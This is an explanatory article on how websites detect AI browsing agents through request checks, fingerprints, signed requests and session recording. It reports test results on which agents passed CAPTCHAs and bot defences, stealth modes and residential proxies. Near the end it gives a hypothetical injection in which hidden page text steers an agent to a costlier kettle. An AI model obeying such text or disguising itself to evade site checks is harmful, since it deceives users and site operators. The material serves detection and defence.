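# Session-level monitoring of AI browsing agents: recording, replay and detection

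## Requests, sessions and browsing agents

Session-level monitoring means recording and analysing whole visits to a website, from the first page a visitor opens to the last. It gained a new use when language models began to operate web browsers. A *browsing agent* is software in which a language model chooses each step and controls a real browser to carry out a user's task, such as booking a flight. A single request to a website from such an agent can look the same as one from a person, because both come from the same kind of browser. Differences tend to appear over the whole visit, in the order of pages, the length of pauses, and the way the visitor types, scrolls and clicks.

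### One purchase, from first page to checkout

Suppose a person wants a blue kettle from an online shop. What reaches the shop's server is a series of *requests*, messages in which the browser asks for a page or sends data:

1. The browser asks for the home page.
2. It sends the search words "blue kettle" and receives a list of results.
3. It asks for the page of one kettle.
4. It sends an instruction to put that kettle in the cart.
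5. It asks for the checkout page.
6. It sends the buyer's name, address and card details, and the server answers with an order number.

A real log would hold many more lines, since every page also pulls in images and scripts.

HTTP, the protocol that carries these messages, does not link the six together. Each request is independent of the others, as *Cookies and Session Management*, a chapter of CS 161's computer security textbook, explains, so the shop needs another way to keep the kettle in the cart from one page to the next. It uses a *cookie*, a small piece of data that the server gives to the browser and the browser returns with later requests. *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (Barth, 2011), a technical standard for cookies, gives the example of a server that sends a "session identifier" with the value 31d4d96e407aad42, which the browser then repeats each time. According to Google's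 *What are cookies?*, a shopping-cart cookie holds an ID with which the shop looks up the cart in its own storage, rather than a list of the products.

A *session* is one visitor's activity in one continuous visit. It consists of the requests that carry one identifier and what the visitor does on the pages. The identifier belongs to the browser, so if the person lets an agent take over after choosing the kettle, the cookie stays the same. If the browser deletes the cookie halfway through the visit, the log shows two sessions.

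Many of the person's actions produce no request, such as moving the pointer over the results, scrolling down and back up, or correcting a mistyped house number. The browser creates an *event* for each action, a record that scripts on the page can read. MDN's *Introduction to events*, part of Mozilla's reference for web developers, explains that events fire inside the browser window and that a script reacts to one only if a developer has attached a listener for it. Listeners attach to the *DOM*, the Document Object Model, which MDN's *Document Object Model (DOM)* describes as a tree in memory that represents the page and that scripts can read and change. The shop doesn't receive these events unless a script forwards them.

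Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a script of this kind for a test website. It records key presses, clicks, scrolling and pointer movement (at most one pointer reading every 16 milliseconds, about once per screen refresh) and holds the timestamped events in memory. It sends the batch when the page closes, when the tab goes out of view, or when more than 5,000 events have accumulated. Every batch carries a session identifier and a sequence number so that the server can put the batches in order. The researchers did not send data more often because the script's own messages would have mixed with the visitor's requests and distorted the counts. However, a shop that waits for the page to close cannot use those events to make decisions while the visitor is still on the page.

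### How an agent buys the same kettle

A browsing agent works in a loop. It observes the page, the model chooses an action, other software executes the action, and the loop starts again with the changed page. OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers, breaks this into five steps:

1. The developer's code sends the model a task.
2. The code inspects the model's reply, which contains one or more actions, such as a click at a given point.
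3. The code runs those actions in order.
4. It takes a new screenshot and sends it back.
5. The cycle repeats until the model stops asking for actions.

The code around the model is the *harness*, which the guide compares to "the hands on the keyboard and mouse". *WebFovea* (2026) presents an agent whose model does not control the browser directly. At each step, the model receives the task, the text of its earlier thoughts and actions, and the five latest screenshots. It then replies with a thought and a single action.

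The harness produces the key presses and clicks that a website records, so two agents with the same model can behave quite differently on a page. Kang and colleagues relied on this when they gave three open-source agents the same model, so that they would identify the agents and not the model.

Agents also differ in what they observe. Some harnesses convert the DOM into text and number each element, so the model can answer with something like "click [1582]", an example that *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) takes from the WebArena benchmark. Others send a screenshot, and the model returns screen coordinates. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) calls an agent hybrid if it combines the two, for instance by pairing a view of the DOM with a screenshot taken at the same moment. If the kettle's "add to cart" button is below the visible part of the page, an agent that works from screenshots may have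 to scroll and look again before it can choose the button, as Kang and colleagues point out, while an agent that reads the DOM may already have the button in its list. Both send the same cart request, but the events before it differ.

An agent can take more than one action in each pass through the loop. The current version of OpenAI's guide recommends having its GPT-6 Astra model write code to operate the interface, and a script can combine several actions with loops and conditions. A shop would then record a run of quick actions followed by a pause, whereas an older agent paused before every click.

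The agent, told to buy the cheapest blue kettle, sends the six requests listed above. Each request is for a page that exists, carries the right cookie and contains a well-formed address, so the server has no reason to refuse any of them. Together, though, the requests look odd, because the visitor opened only one kettle's page, never went back to the results, and left nine or ten seconds between pages. If the shop also collects events, its log may record the pointer appearing at each button without moving there, and the address field filling all at once.

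These signs do not prove that a visitor is an agent. A customer replacing a broken kettle with the same model also goes straight to the checkout, and a browser's autofill fills in an address instantly. Not all agents keep an even pace, either. In Kang and colleagues' measurements, ChatGPT's requests arrived in short bursts with long pauses between them.

### Cloud agents, local agents and other bots

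A *cloud agent* operates a browser on a remote machine that belongs to the operator (the company or person running the agent) or to a hosting firm. Its requests come from the remote machine's address, and its browser starts without the cookies on the user's computer. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026), a study of seven browsing agents, puts ChatGPT Agent and Manus in this group.

A *local agent* works in a browser on the user's machine. It may be an extension, such as Claude for Chrome, part of the browser itself, as in Perplexity's Comet, or a separate program that controls an ordinary browser from outside. Its requests can come from a home connection, and the browser identifies itself in the same generic way as millions of others, so Wang and colleagues conclude that network address and browser name cannot distinguish such an agent from a person. Local agents have become more important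 during 2026. OpenAI shut down its browser, Atlas, in August, and in October it gave its ChatGPT extension control of the user's Chrome tabs, including sites where the user is already signed in, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT for Chrome So It Can Read Your Tabs*. Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT gains control of Chrome tabs to fill forms and send messages* that only the extension's Work mode acts on pages, while Chat mode just reads them.

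A "local" agent uses the browser on the user's machine, but its model can run elsewhere. Jacobs reports in *Google introduces agentic AI browsing to Chrome with "Auto Browse"* that Auto Browse opens its own tabs in the user's Chrome but streams the page interactions to Google's servers, where Gemini models process them. Auto Browse can fill in an order form, but it stops before the final checkout. In the kettle session, this means that software makes the first five requests and a person makes the last, all with the same cookie, so a detector cannot correctly label the whole session "human" or "agent".

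Both kinds of agent differ from crawlers, which collect pages in bulk. Akamai, which delivers and protects websites, now sorts AI traffic into crawlers that gather training data, crawlers that build search indexes, and "fetchers and agents" that act on a user's request (Lyons, 2026, *Introducing More Granular Controls for AI Bot Traffic*). The last category is too broad for a shop, because a fetcher reads a page so that a chatbot can summarise it, while an agent may place an order. Wang and colleagues sensibly distinguish between the two.

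Scripted bots resemble browsing agents more closely, since a script can also fill a cart. In Help Net Security's *AI agent detection signals that still work when agents look human*, Zohaib Ahmed, who heads the detection vendor Resemble AI, says that a bot follows its script, while an agent works toward a goal and chooses its steps along the way. If the cart button moves, a rigid script may fail, but an agent can look for the button again. An agent's path may therefore vary from one run to the next.

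### Who can watch

Two parties can monitor the purchase, and each holds a different part of the record. The website's operators have the requests, the cookies, the customer's earlier orders and whatever events their own script collects. They have this data for every visitor, so they can compare visitors, but it covers only their own pages. They don't see the instruction the user typed, the model's reasoning or the agent's visit to a rival shop five minutes earlier.

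The operator of a browsing agent can record its sessions in detail. *Back to Basics* (2026), a paper on training web agents, describes a harness that can save the page's address and title, a snapshot of its HTML, the scroll position, a screenshot, and every HTTP request with its content and the response at each action. The researchers also kept the server's request log, which an operator would not normally have for somebody else's shop. An operator cannot tell how its agent compares with the shop's human customers, or whether the shop has quietly flagged it.

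"The operator" may be several organisations. Under OpenAI's current guide, the developer's application owns the session and its permissions, page text or screenshots go to OpenAI, and a hosting company may supply the browser under its own data policy. OpenAI warns that turning off storage in a request does not stop all data retention. When someone runs an open-source agent on their own laptop, that person is the operator, and any action log may exist only on the laptop.

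### Three questions that need separate answers

"Detecting agents" can mean determining whether software is driving the session, whose software it is, or whether the session does harm. Evidence that helps answer one of these questions is often poor evidence for another.

Most bot detection tries to determine whether a session is automated, which is a yes-or-no question except in mixed sessions like the one above. Attribution also requires identifying whose agent it is. Kang and colleagues trained a classifier to sort sessions among six agents, conventional crawlers and humans, and it made no mistakes in their experiment. All the agents had received the same instructions for the same small website, so this result is closer to a best case than to what a busy shop could expect. Attribution is easy for agents that identify themselves. Ahmed's interview distinguishes these *declared* agents from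 *undeclared* ones, which neither announce nor hide themselves, and *disguised* ones, which alter their traces to pass for ordinary visitors. A cryptographic signature on the request makes a declared agent's identity hard to fake.

Detecting an agent does not show whether its purpose is harmful. Wang and colleagues set out to detect agents regardless of intent, and their classifier's categories do not separate good purposes from bad ones. An agent that buys one kettle as a birthday present and an agent that buys up scarce stock for resale, one kettle per account, can produce the same six requests and the same events. Knowing the operator's name does not distinguish them either, because both buyers could be customers of the same product. A person typing by hand can also use a stolen card, so a shop that treats all automation as harmful will turn away legitimate buyers and still let some thieves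 through.

### Counting a detector's mistakes

Claims about detectors use a few ratios, and an invented example shows how they relate. A shop runs a detector over its 1,000 sessions, 100 of which are by agents.

| | Flagged as agent | Not flagged | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent sessions | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Human sessions | 18 | 882 | 900 |

*Precision* is the share of flags that are right: 90 out of 108, or 83%. *Recall* is the share of agent sessions that the detector catches: 90 out of 100, or 90%. The *F1 score* is the harmonic mean of the two,

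$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}},$$

which here comes to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The *false positive rate* is the share of human sessions that the detector wrongly flags: 18 out of 900, or 2%.

Precision depends heavily on how common agents are. If only 10 of the 1,000 sessions come from agents, the same detector, with 90% recall and a 2% false positive rate, catches 9 agents and flags about 20 people. Precision falls to 31% and F1 to 0.46, even though recall and the false positive rate haven't changed.

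Published scores depend on the mix of traffic tested and on what counts as an error. Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 sessions from each of seven agents and 546 from humans, so agent sessions outnumbered human ones by almost 13 to 1. Few shops have traffic like that. Their F1 scores also measure attribution, so mistaking one agent for another counts as an error. A version of their classifier that used only browser and device attributes scored 0.82, largely because it confused three agents with one another. That confusion would not matter to a shop that only wanted to know whether a visitor was automated.

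Their best version scored a perfect 1.0 on the held-out fifth of the data, which contained roughly 109 human sessions. Zero errors in 109 independent sessions is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true false positive rate of nearly 3%. These were not fully independent, because 56 students supplied all the human sessions in the dataset. For a shop with 100,000 human sessions a day, a 3% rate would mean 3,000 wrongly flagged sessions.

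## What checks on a single request catch and miss

A shop that could recognise an agent on the first page would have little reason to record the rest of the visit. Several checks try to do this, using information that arrives in a fixed order: the visitor's network address, then the handshake that sets up encryption, then the request headers. Once the page loads, a script can read the browser's attributes, and the site can set a challenge before it shows anything more.

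Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested agents against all of these checks. They built ten *honey sites*, websites that exist only to record their visitors. One site had no defences, and each of the others had one or more. In January and February 2026, the researchers sent 12 tools to the sites: three scrapers that fetch pages without a browser, three frameworks for scripting a browser, and six agents (OpenClaw, Claude for Chrome, Crawl4AI, BrowserUse, ChatGPT Agent and Skyvern). Most of the agents had to fill in a short form and submit it with an identifier that changed at every page load, so a cached copy of the page would not work. The final dataset holds 1,383 visits. For comparison, the researchers made 40 visits by hand on the same two Linux machines that ran the local agents.

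### The network address

An *IP address* identifies the connection that a request comes from. Reputation services label addresses by whether they belong to a hosting company and whether they have a record of abuse. These labels help detect agents that browse from a data centre. Fayolle and colleagues found that 88% of ChatGPT Agent's addresses belonged to hosting infrastructure.

The same service flagged none of the local agents' addresses, because those agents shared a connection with the human visitors. When an agent runs on a home connection, a shop that blocks its address also blocks the household. The service also missed most addresses used by two cloud agents, Skyvern and the ordinary cloud version of BrowserUse. Each reached the honey sites through more than 30 different networks, and the service classed only 1–2% of their addresses as hosting. The researchers attribute this to residential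 proxies, which relay traffic through home connections.

Checks that rely on the IP address also let crude bots in. In tests run from a university network, Cloudflare's free Bot Fight Mode did not stop cURL, a command-line tool that includes its name in every request. The researchers found that the mode blocked only traffic from known data centres.

### The TLS handshake

*TLS* is the protocol that encrypts web traffic. Before encryption starts, the visitor's software sends a message called a Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods (cipher suites) and optional features (extensions) it supports. The list depends on the software, so Chrome and a Python script produce different ones. JA4, a widely used format, condenses the message into a short code. For example, a code that begins "t13d1516h2" stands for a TCP connection using TLS 1.3 with 15 cipher suites, 16 extensions and HTTP/2.

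The method does well against simple bots. Jarad and Bıçakcı (2026), in *When Handshakes Tell the Truth*, trained classifiers on a public database of JA4 codes and reached an F1 score of 0.973. That score is probably inflated, because they labelled a record as a bad bot if its application name contained the word "bot" and also used the application name as an input. The most influential inputs came from the handshake, but some of the accuracy may come from the application name.

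Handshake fingerprinting stops working once a bot uses a real browser. Jarad and Bıçakcı point out that a tool controlling a real copy of Chrome uses Chrome's network code, so its handshake is identical to a person's. Fayolle and colleagues observed that when OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome worked through Chrome, every JA4 code they produced also appeared in the human visits. ChatGPT Agent, however, had a code that no other tool shared.

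A shop can also expect several codes from one legitimate browser, because the code changes when the browser resumes an earlier connection or switches from TCP to QUIC, a newer way of carrying traffic.

### The headers

Each request carries *headers*, lines of text that describe the request and the software that sent it. The User-Agent header names the browser and operating system, but the sender can write anything there. A site can refuse requests whose User-Agent names a known bot, or list unwelcome bots in robots.txt, a file that asks crawlers to stay out. On the honey sites, all six agents got past both measures. The only one of the 12 tools they stopped was scrapy, a scraper that obeys robots.txt by default.

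Contradictions between signals are more useful than names. If the User-Agent header names Chrome but the handshake matches a Python library, one of them is false. Headers can also contradict one another. Browsers add Sec-Fetch headers, which describe the type of request and what triggered it, and these must follow certain rules. Kang and colleagues found that Browser Use broke the rules, while AutoGen, another open-source agent, sent inconsistent User-Agent headers. Both flaws are in the agents' harnesses, so their developers could fix them. In the same study, Claude and Gemini had almost identical handshakes and headers, and the researchers needed pointer movement and key presses to tell them apart.

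### The browser fingerprint

Once a page loads, its script can read dozens of attributes, such as screen size, fonts, number of processor cores, time zone, and which permissions the browser grants. Together these make up the *browser fingerprint*. A cloud agent's fingerprint tends to stand out because all its users share a few identical machines. ChatGPT Agent always had a screen of 1280 × 960 pixels, which no other tool in Fayolle and colleagues' data had, and its browser listed 13 processor cores. Skyvern's listed 32. Browsers controlled by the standard scripting frameworks are even easier to detect, because they set a property called navigator.webdriver that marks them as automated.

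With a local agent, most of these attributes describe the user's own computer. The rest reflect changes the agent's software makes, such as the state of the browser's permissions. Even on those attributes, the researchers found that visits by Claude for Chrome were close to their human visits.

Some agents offer a "stealth" mode that alters the fingerprint to look more ordinary. These modes often made it look less ordinary, because an altered attribute has to agree with all the others. Crawl4AI's stealth mode, for example, reported a nonstandard value for one permission. BrowserUse's stealth mode did badly because 98% of its IP addresses came from hosting companies with a record of abuse, compared with 2% without stealth. The researchers could not tell whether the product was misconfigured.

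### Challenges

As a last resort, a site can challenge the visitor. A *CAPTCHA* is a test that people are supposed to pass and software to fail. Older ones ask the visitor to read distorted text or pick out images. Newer ones, such as Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, mostly work without a puzzle and score the browser and its behaviour in the background, so they have the same weaknesses as the checks above. A *proof-of-work* challenge makes the visitor's computer solve a small calculation before the page opens, which tests whether the visitor runs scripts and has computing time to spare. The calculations add up for a visitor fetching a million pages but take almost no time for one buying a kettle. A real browser runs the calculation whether a person or an agent is using it.

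The outcomes on the honey sites were as follows. The last column combines Bot Fight Mode with Cloudflare's option to block AI bots.

| Visitor | reCAPTCHA v3 | Prosopo CAPTCHA | Anubis (proof-of-work) | Turnstile | Cloudflare bot blocking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humans | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Scrapers | blocked | blocked | blocked | blocked | passed |
| Scripting frameworks | passed | blocked | passed | blocked | passed |
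| OpenClaw | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Sonnet 4.5 | passed | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| Claude for Chrome, Opus 4.5 | passed | blocked | passed | passed | passed |
| ChatGPT Agent | passed | passed | passed | blocked | passed |
| Skyvern | blocked | timed out | passed | passed | passed |
| BrowserUse | passed | blocked | passed | passed | passed |
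| BrowserUse, stealth | blocked | blocked | passed | passed | blocked |
| Crawl4AI | passed | blocked | passed | passed | blocked |
| Crawl4AI, stealth | blocked | blocked | passed | blocked | passed |
| Crawl4AI, "undetected" | blocked | blocked | passed | passed | passed |

Two local agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, passed every test, including the two sites that combined several defences, though Claude for Chrome did so with only one of its two models. Proof-of-work stopped no agent. The stealth results are more mixed than the paper's summary suggests. Both of Crawl4AI's stealth modes failed reCAPTCHA, which the plain version passed, but got past the Cloudflare blocking that stopped the plain version.

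These results record whether a tool got through but not how often, and the researchers used each CAPTCHA with its default settings. The agents' models and the defences have both changed since February. Still, the results for Cloudflare's products agree with those of Wang and colleagues, who found that Cloudflare's detection caught one of the seven agents they tested.

### Signed requests

All the checks so far try to expose a visitor who has not said what it is. *Web Bot Auth* is a scheme for operators who want their agents to be recognisable. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the protocol, which works like this:

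1. The operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory, normally at a fixed location on its own domain.
2. Before the agent sends a request, its software chooses which parts of the request to sign. These must include the site's host name or the full address of the page, and the header that points to the key directory. The software adds a creation time, an expiry time and an identifier for the key, then signs all of this with the private key. The format follows RFC 9421, a 2024 standard for signing HTTP messages.
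3. The request goes out with three extra headers, which contain the signature, the list of what it covers, and the location of the directory.
4. The site fetches the public key, or uses a stored copy, and checks the signature. A company that handles traffic for the site, such as Cloudflare, can do this on its behalf.

Nobody can produce a valid signature without the private key, so a bot that only copies an agent's name into its User-Agent header fails the check. Simon Willison, a software developer, recorded a signed request from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025. Its User-Agent header looked like ordinary Chrome's, but its signature headers pointed to OpenAI's directory. The signature covered the host, the type of request and the page, and it expired after an hour.

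Those choices matter, because the protocol requires less. A signature that covers only the host name stays valid for any page and any form on that host until it expires, so somebody who intercepts one request can reuse it. Even a signature on the page's full address does not cover the content of a form unless the agent also signs a digest of that content. In the kettle order, the delivery address could change on the way without invalidating the signature. (Ordinary encryption makes such interference difficult.)

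By Meunier and Major's definition, a valid signature shows only that someone who holds a key published at that location signed the covered parts. The shop infers who runs the client from who owns the domain. That inference is safe for a famous domain but worth little for one registered last week. It can also point to the wrong company. Cloudflare rents out browsers under the name Browser Rendering. According to Cloudflare's *The age of agents*, these browsers sign with one identity, while a scanner that runs on them signs with its own. If a customer has no signature of its own, the shop learns only whose browser the customer rented.

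A signature also does not show that an agent will behave well. Akamai warns that scalpers could exploit the trust a site places in an authenticated agent. A script can use an agent's authenticated identity, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) notes, so the signature does not establish that a language model is choosing the steps.

Most requests have no signature, and Meunier and Major say a site cannot conclude from this that the sender is automated, human or evasive. Likewise, if the site tries to fetch the key and fails, they say it should treat the request as unverified, not invalid. A shop that sorted its visitors into "signed agents" and "people" would count every undeclared agent as a person.

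The protocol is still a draft. The working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, adopted it on 1 September 2026, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for charging agents for access. The adopted version is Meunier and Major's draft 00, which expires in March 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

Several large operators have started signing their agents' requests anyway. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* states that the browser signs its outbound requests and that Akamai, Cloudflare, Vercel and the bot-detection company HUMAN verify them automatically. AWS, Amazon's cloud division, says its hosted browser for agents signs every request if the customer turns the feature on. Google's *Authenticate requests with Web Bot Auth (experimental)* says that only some requests from its Google-Agent are signed, and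 advises sites to keep checking IP addresses and User-Agent headers as well. The detection vendor Fingerprint's directory, *AI agent bots*, also lists Manus, Browserbase, xAI's Grok Bot and OpenAI's Dots as signed, but marks Meta's Muse "unknown".

Most of these products run their browsers in the cloud, where the operator can guard the private key. Local agents are harder to include because users can copy a key stored on their laptops. The scheme therefore works best for agents that sites can already identify by address and fingerprint. Signing requests also does not guarantee access. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, ChatGPT Agent was the only tool that identified itself with signature headers, and Turnstile blocked it, while two agents that did not identify themselves passed every defence.

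### Telling agents apart without watching them

Even if the defences on sale let agents through, a site may not need to watch the whole session to detect them. Fayolle and colleagues make the strongest case for this. They trained a classifier to name the tool behind each visit, or to label it human, using only data from one page load, with no typing, scrolling, pointer movement or timing between pages. The classifier was right 59.6% of the time using address features alone and 45.4% using the TLS handshake alone. With both, it was right 80.6% of the time, classifying the cloud agents perfectly but still mixing up the local tools. Its accuracy was 93.1% with the browser fingerprint alone and 99.3% with all three layers combined.

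The two agents that passed every defence were still recognisable on arrival. This result is more impressive because the local agents and the humans used the same two machines and the same network, so the classifier must have found a difference in the browser other than hardware or address. If the method remained accurate on a busy shop's traffic, the shop could decide whether a visitor was an agent before the visitor clicked anything, without logging anyone's keystrokes. It probably would remain fairly accurate for cloud agents, because their machines are unusual and all alike.

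There are good reasons to doubt it for local agents. The human data came from only 40 visits, all made by the researchers. The classifier was trained on four-fifths of the data and tested on the rest, so each test included about eight human visits. Even with no errors in eight visits, the false positive rate could be as high as about 31% at the 95% confidence level. The researchers repeated the split ten times, but each repeat drew on the same 40 visits. Visits from each machine also appeared in both the training and test data, so the classifier only had to recognise two computers it had been trained on. A real shop's customers use thousands of combinations of device, browser and settings, and a permission setting that marked an agent on those two machines may be ordinary elsewhere.

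The data may also contain accidental clues, because attributes such as battery state, window size and the amount of browser storage in use can differ between batches of test visits for reasons unrelated to the agent. Every tool in the test was also in the training data, so the figures don't show how well detection works on new agents. Fingerprints go out of date as well; several of the tools changed noticeably during the four-month study.

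A product like Turnstile has to avoid turning away real people on every kind of device, so it can't treat a slightly odd browser as proof of automation. The classifier wasn't under that constraint, which may explain much of the gap between it and the commercial defences.

A check on arrival cannot identify a mixed session, in which control passes between a person and an agent. If a customer compares kettles for ten minutes and then tells an extension to finish the order, no agent was at work on the first page. The shop could repeat the check on every page, but the browser, computer and connection stay the same after the handover, and an extension that is installed but idle may leave the same traces as one that is filling in the form.

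## How a session is recorded and replayed

A shop can notice that an agent has taken over from a person halfway through a visit only if it has a record of what happened on its pages after they loaded. This record is called a *session recording*, and reconstructing the visit from it is called *session replay*. There are two main recording methods. *DOM recording* stores the structure of the page and every later change to it, so that a player can rebuild the page. *Screen recording* stores images of what the browser displayed. In practice, a website can use only DOM recording, while whoever runs the browser can use either.

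### Recording the page

A web page needs the visitor's permission to capture the screen, so background recorders need another method. Fisher (2024), in *How does HotJar record your screen?*, starts with the simplest one, a script that sends the page's HTML to a server once a second. This script misses whatever happens between two copies, leaves out things that aren't in the HTML, such as the scroll position, and sends mostly the same text every time. A better script uses the browser's MutationObserver feature to detect each change to the DOM as it happens, and sends only the changes.

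The open-source library rrweb, short for "record and replay the web", works this way. Its users include Sentry, Datadog, PostHog and Mixpanel, according to rrweb's project page, and all four sell monitoring or analytics to other companies. A recording proceeds as follows:

1. The site includes rrweb's script in its pages. By default, the script starts recording when the page has finished loading.
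2. The script stores the page's address and the window size, then a *full snapshot*, which lists every element on the page and gives each one a number.
3. From then on, it stores an event for each change to the page and each action by the visitor. Every event has a timestamp and refers to elements by number. If the cart counter goes from 0 to 1, the event contains only the counter's number and its new text.
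4. The site's own code collects the events and sends them to a server in batches, for instance every ten seconds.

To save space, rrweb uses number codes for the kinds of event, which Potters (2025), in *What is rrweb?*, lists. A click on the "Add to cart" button might look like this:

```
{ "type": 3,
  "data": { "source": 2, "type": 2, "id": 42, "x": 905, "y": 412 },
  "timestamp": 1796461206710 }
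```

The outer type of 3 means a change since the snapshot, the source of 2 means a mouse action, and the inner type of 2 means a click. The button is element 42, the pointer was at (905, 412), and the timestamp is in milliseconds since the start of 1970.

Potters lists 17 sources of such changes. They include changes to the contents of a form field but not key presses. An rrweb recording can therefore show a field filling up letter by letter, but not how long the visitor held each key down. The library also keeps only some pointer positions, to save space. A shop that wants finer measurements has to collect them with a separate script, as Kang and colleagues did.

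Some events never reach the server, because the browser may cancel whatever a page is still sending when a visitor closes the tab or follows a link. Amplitude's *Rebuilding session replay’s delivery layer to be lighter on your page* reports that the analytics company's recorder used to lose the last batch of events from sessions that ended quickly. The recorder now passes the remaining events to a browser function that can deliver them after the page has gone, but that function typically accepts no more than 64 KB. If there is more, the recorder drops the newest events, because a player needs the older ones to replay anything that follows. The moments just before a visitor leaves a page are therefore the most likely to be missing.

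### Rebuilding the page

The player builds the page from the full snapshot, then applies each change at its recorded time. A browser's ordinary timer can run late on a busy computer. *How does session replay work Part3*, by rrweb maintainer yz-yu, describes a replacement that corrects itself continually and is rarely off by more than one screen refresh. If a viewer jumps to the third minute, the player applies all the earlier changes immediately and continues from there at normal speed. It also draws a cursor at the recorded positions and imitates effects such as a button changing colour under the pointer.

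The player doesn't run the page's own scripts, and doesn't need to, because the recording already contains the effects they had during the visit. It puts the rebuilt page in a *sandbox*, a frame in which the browser blocks scripts, pop-ups and form submissions, as *How does session replay work part4* explains. Without the sandbox, replaying a purchase might place the order again.

### Reading a log

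Here is an invented log of a kettle purchase. Times are measured from when the first page opens. The shop masks what visitors type, and the log omits the separate events for pressing and releasing the mouse button.

| Seconds | Kind of event | Content |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.00 | Page information | Address: /kettles/blue-17; window: 1280 × 800 |
| 0.02 | Full snapshot | Element 42 is the "Add to cart" button; element 57 is the cart counter, "0" |
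| 3.10 | Scroll | Down to 340 pixels |
| 4.85 | Scroll | Back up to 120 pixels |
| 6.40 | Pointer movement | Nine positions, from (310, 520) to (905, 412) |
| 6.71 | Click | Element 42 |
| 6.98 | Change to the page | Text of element 57 becomes "1" |
| 9.30 | Page information | Address: /checkout; window: 1280 × 800 |
| 9.33 | Full snapshot | Element 18 is the name field, 23 the address field, 31 the "Place order" button |
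| 15.80 | Input | Element 18: `**********` |
| 15.81 | Input | Element 23: `************************` |
| 24.60 | Click | Element 31 |

The visitor opened the kettle's page, scrolled down and partly back up, moved the pointer to the button and clicked it. The counter changed a quarter of a second later, so the click worked.

The checkout page opened soon afterwards, but no click in the log leads to it. Software may have sent the browser straight to the checkout address, or the visitor may have clicked a link to the cart and the batch containing that click never arrived. The Sec-Fetch headers on the checkout request could help determine which happened.

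At the checkout, the name and address each appeared all at once, a hundredth of a second apart. This is as consistent with autofill as with an agent's harness. Almost nine seconds later, the log shows a click on "Place order" with no recorded pointer movement. A tap on a touchscreen needs no pointer movement, and pressing Enter on the button also produces a click. Since version 2.0, rrweb has recorded whether a click came from a mouse, a pen or a touchscreen. If this click was recorded as coming from a mouse, the missing movement would be harder to explain.

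The person may have chosen the kettle and left the rest to an agent. But someone shopping with autofill and a keyboard could have produced the same log, so I would not want a shop to cancel the order on this evidence.

 The log also ends at the click, so only the server's records show whether the shop accepted the order.

### Recording the screen

Whoever runs the browser can record the images it displays, commonly through the *Chrome DevTools Protocol* (CDP), an interface that lets other software inspect and control Chrome. One CDP command starts a screencast, in which the browser sends out each frame it draws. The reference page *Class StartScreencastCommandSettings*, from the browser-automation library Selenium, lists settings for the image format and for keeping only every nth frame.

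Browserbase, a company that rents out cloud browsers for agents, used rrweb for its replays until it switched to screen recording. Browserbase's *Session Recordings* (2026) announced the change on 15 January 2026. As Browserbase describes it, the new system works like this:

1. The screencast supplies a picture of a tab whenever its contents change. If nothing changes for ten seconds, the system captures nothing.
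2. The browser's machine sends each picture, with a timestamp, straight to storage as a PNG file. PNG files are larger than JPEGs, but producing them takes less processor time, which leaves more for the agent's work.
3. Other machines turn every ten seconds of the session into a piece of video. They can work on all the pieces at once, so with enough machines a six-hour session is ready about as quickly as a six-minute one.
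4. The player downloads the pieces as the viewer reaches them. Up to ten tabs have their own video on a shared timeline, so the viewer can switch tabs and stay at the same moment.

Kernel's *Introducing Browser Session Replays for Web Agents* describes a rival service that records the virtual display the browser runs on. When Kernel tried recording at 1080p alongside a live view, the browsers slowed down and the recordings lost frames, so the company fixed the resolution and capped the frame rate. A heavy recorder can change the pace of a session, which matters to anyone studying an agent's timing.

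### What each method loses

Browserbase stopped using rrweb because its replays were often wrong. They were missing large parts of pages that embedded other pages in frames, and of anything drawn on a *canvas*, an area that a script paints directly instead of building it from page elements. Other replays looked right, but someone watching a few days later might see data from the day of viewing instead of what the agent saw.

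Browserbase was promoting a new product when it wrote this, but Cloudflare, which still uses rrweb, lists many of the same gaps. Cloudflare's *Session recording* says that its recordings leave out the contents of canvases, playing videos and frames from other domains. rrweb can record canvases and frames from other domains, but its guide shows both options switched off by default, and recording those frames requires the recorder to run inside each one. An operator that controls the browser may be able to do that, but a shop can't put its script into a payment company's card form.

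Images are a more likely cause of the outdated replays than the changing clock and weather widget that Browserbase mentions, because rrweb's player doesn't run the scripts that would update those. By default, rrweb stores an image's address but not its content, so the player fetches whatever is at that address when the session is replayed. Dynatrace's *Session Replay* describes a product that avoids a similar problem by saving the page's styling with the session.

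Video better records what a person would have seen, but some agents read the DOM instead of looking at the screen. Suppose a product page contains invisible text with an instruction for agents to choose a more expensive kettle. Such an agent may receive the text and obey it. A DOM recording would normally contain the text, but the video would show only an ordinary page and a strange choice. For an agent that works from screenshots, the video is closer to what the model received.

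DOM recordings are small. Datadog's *Session Replay* gives an expected load of less than 100 kB a minute, so a shop with 100,000 three-minute visits a day would collect at most about 30 GB daily. Pages that change constantly produce more. Amplitude found that compressing events in batches, rather than one at a time as before, usually saved another 22–24%, though it tested only 20 sessions from one application. Video costs more, mainly because of the processing. People watch only about 8% of Browserbase's sessions, so its system can prepare the first 30 seconds of video and process the rest only when somebody presses play.

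Event recordings are also much easier to search than video. PostHog's *Session replay architecture* describes a system that counts clicks, key presses and pointer activity as the events arrive, and stores the counts in a database with the addresses visited and the number of errors. A shop could list every session that reached the checkout with no pointer activity, without replaying any of them. Searching video this way requires a separate log of actions.

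Private data is easier to keep out of a DOM recording, because the script can replace text with asterisks before it leaves the browser. Datadog's *Session Replay Privacy Options* states that masked data never reaches the company's servers in its original form. The defaults vary a good deal:

| Recorder | Masked by default |
| --- | --- |
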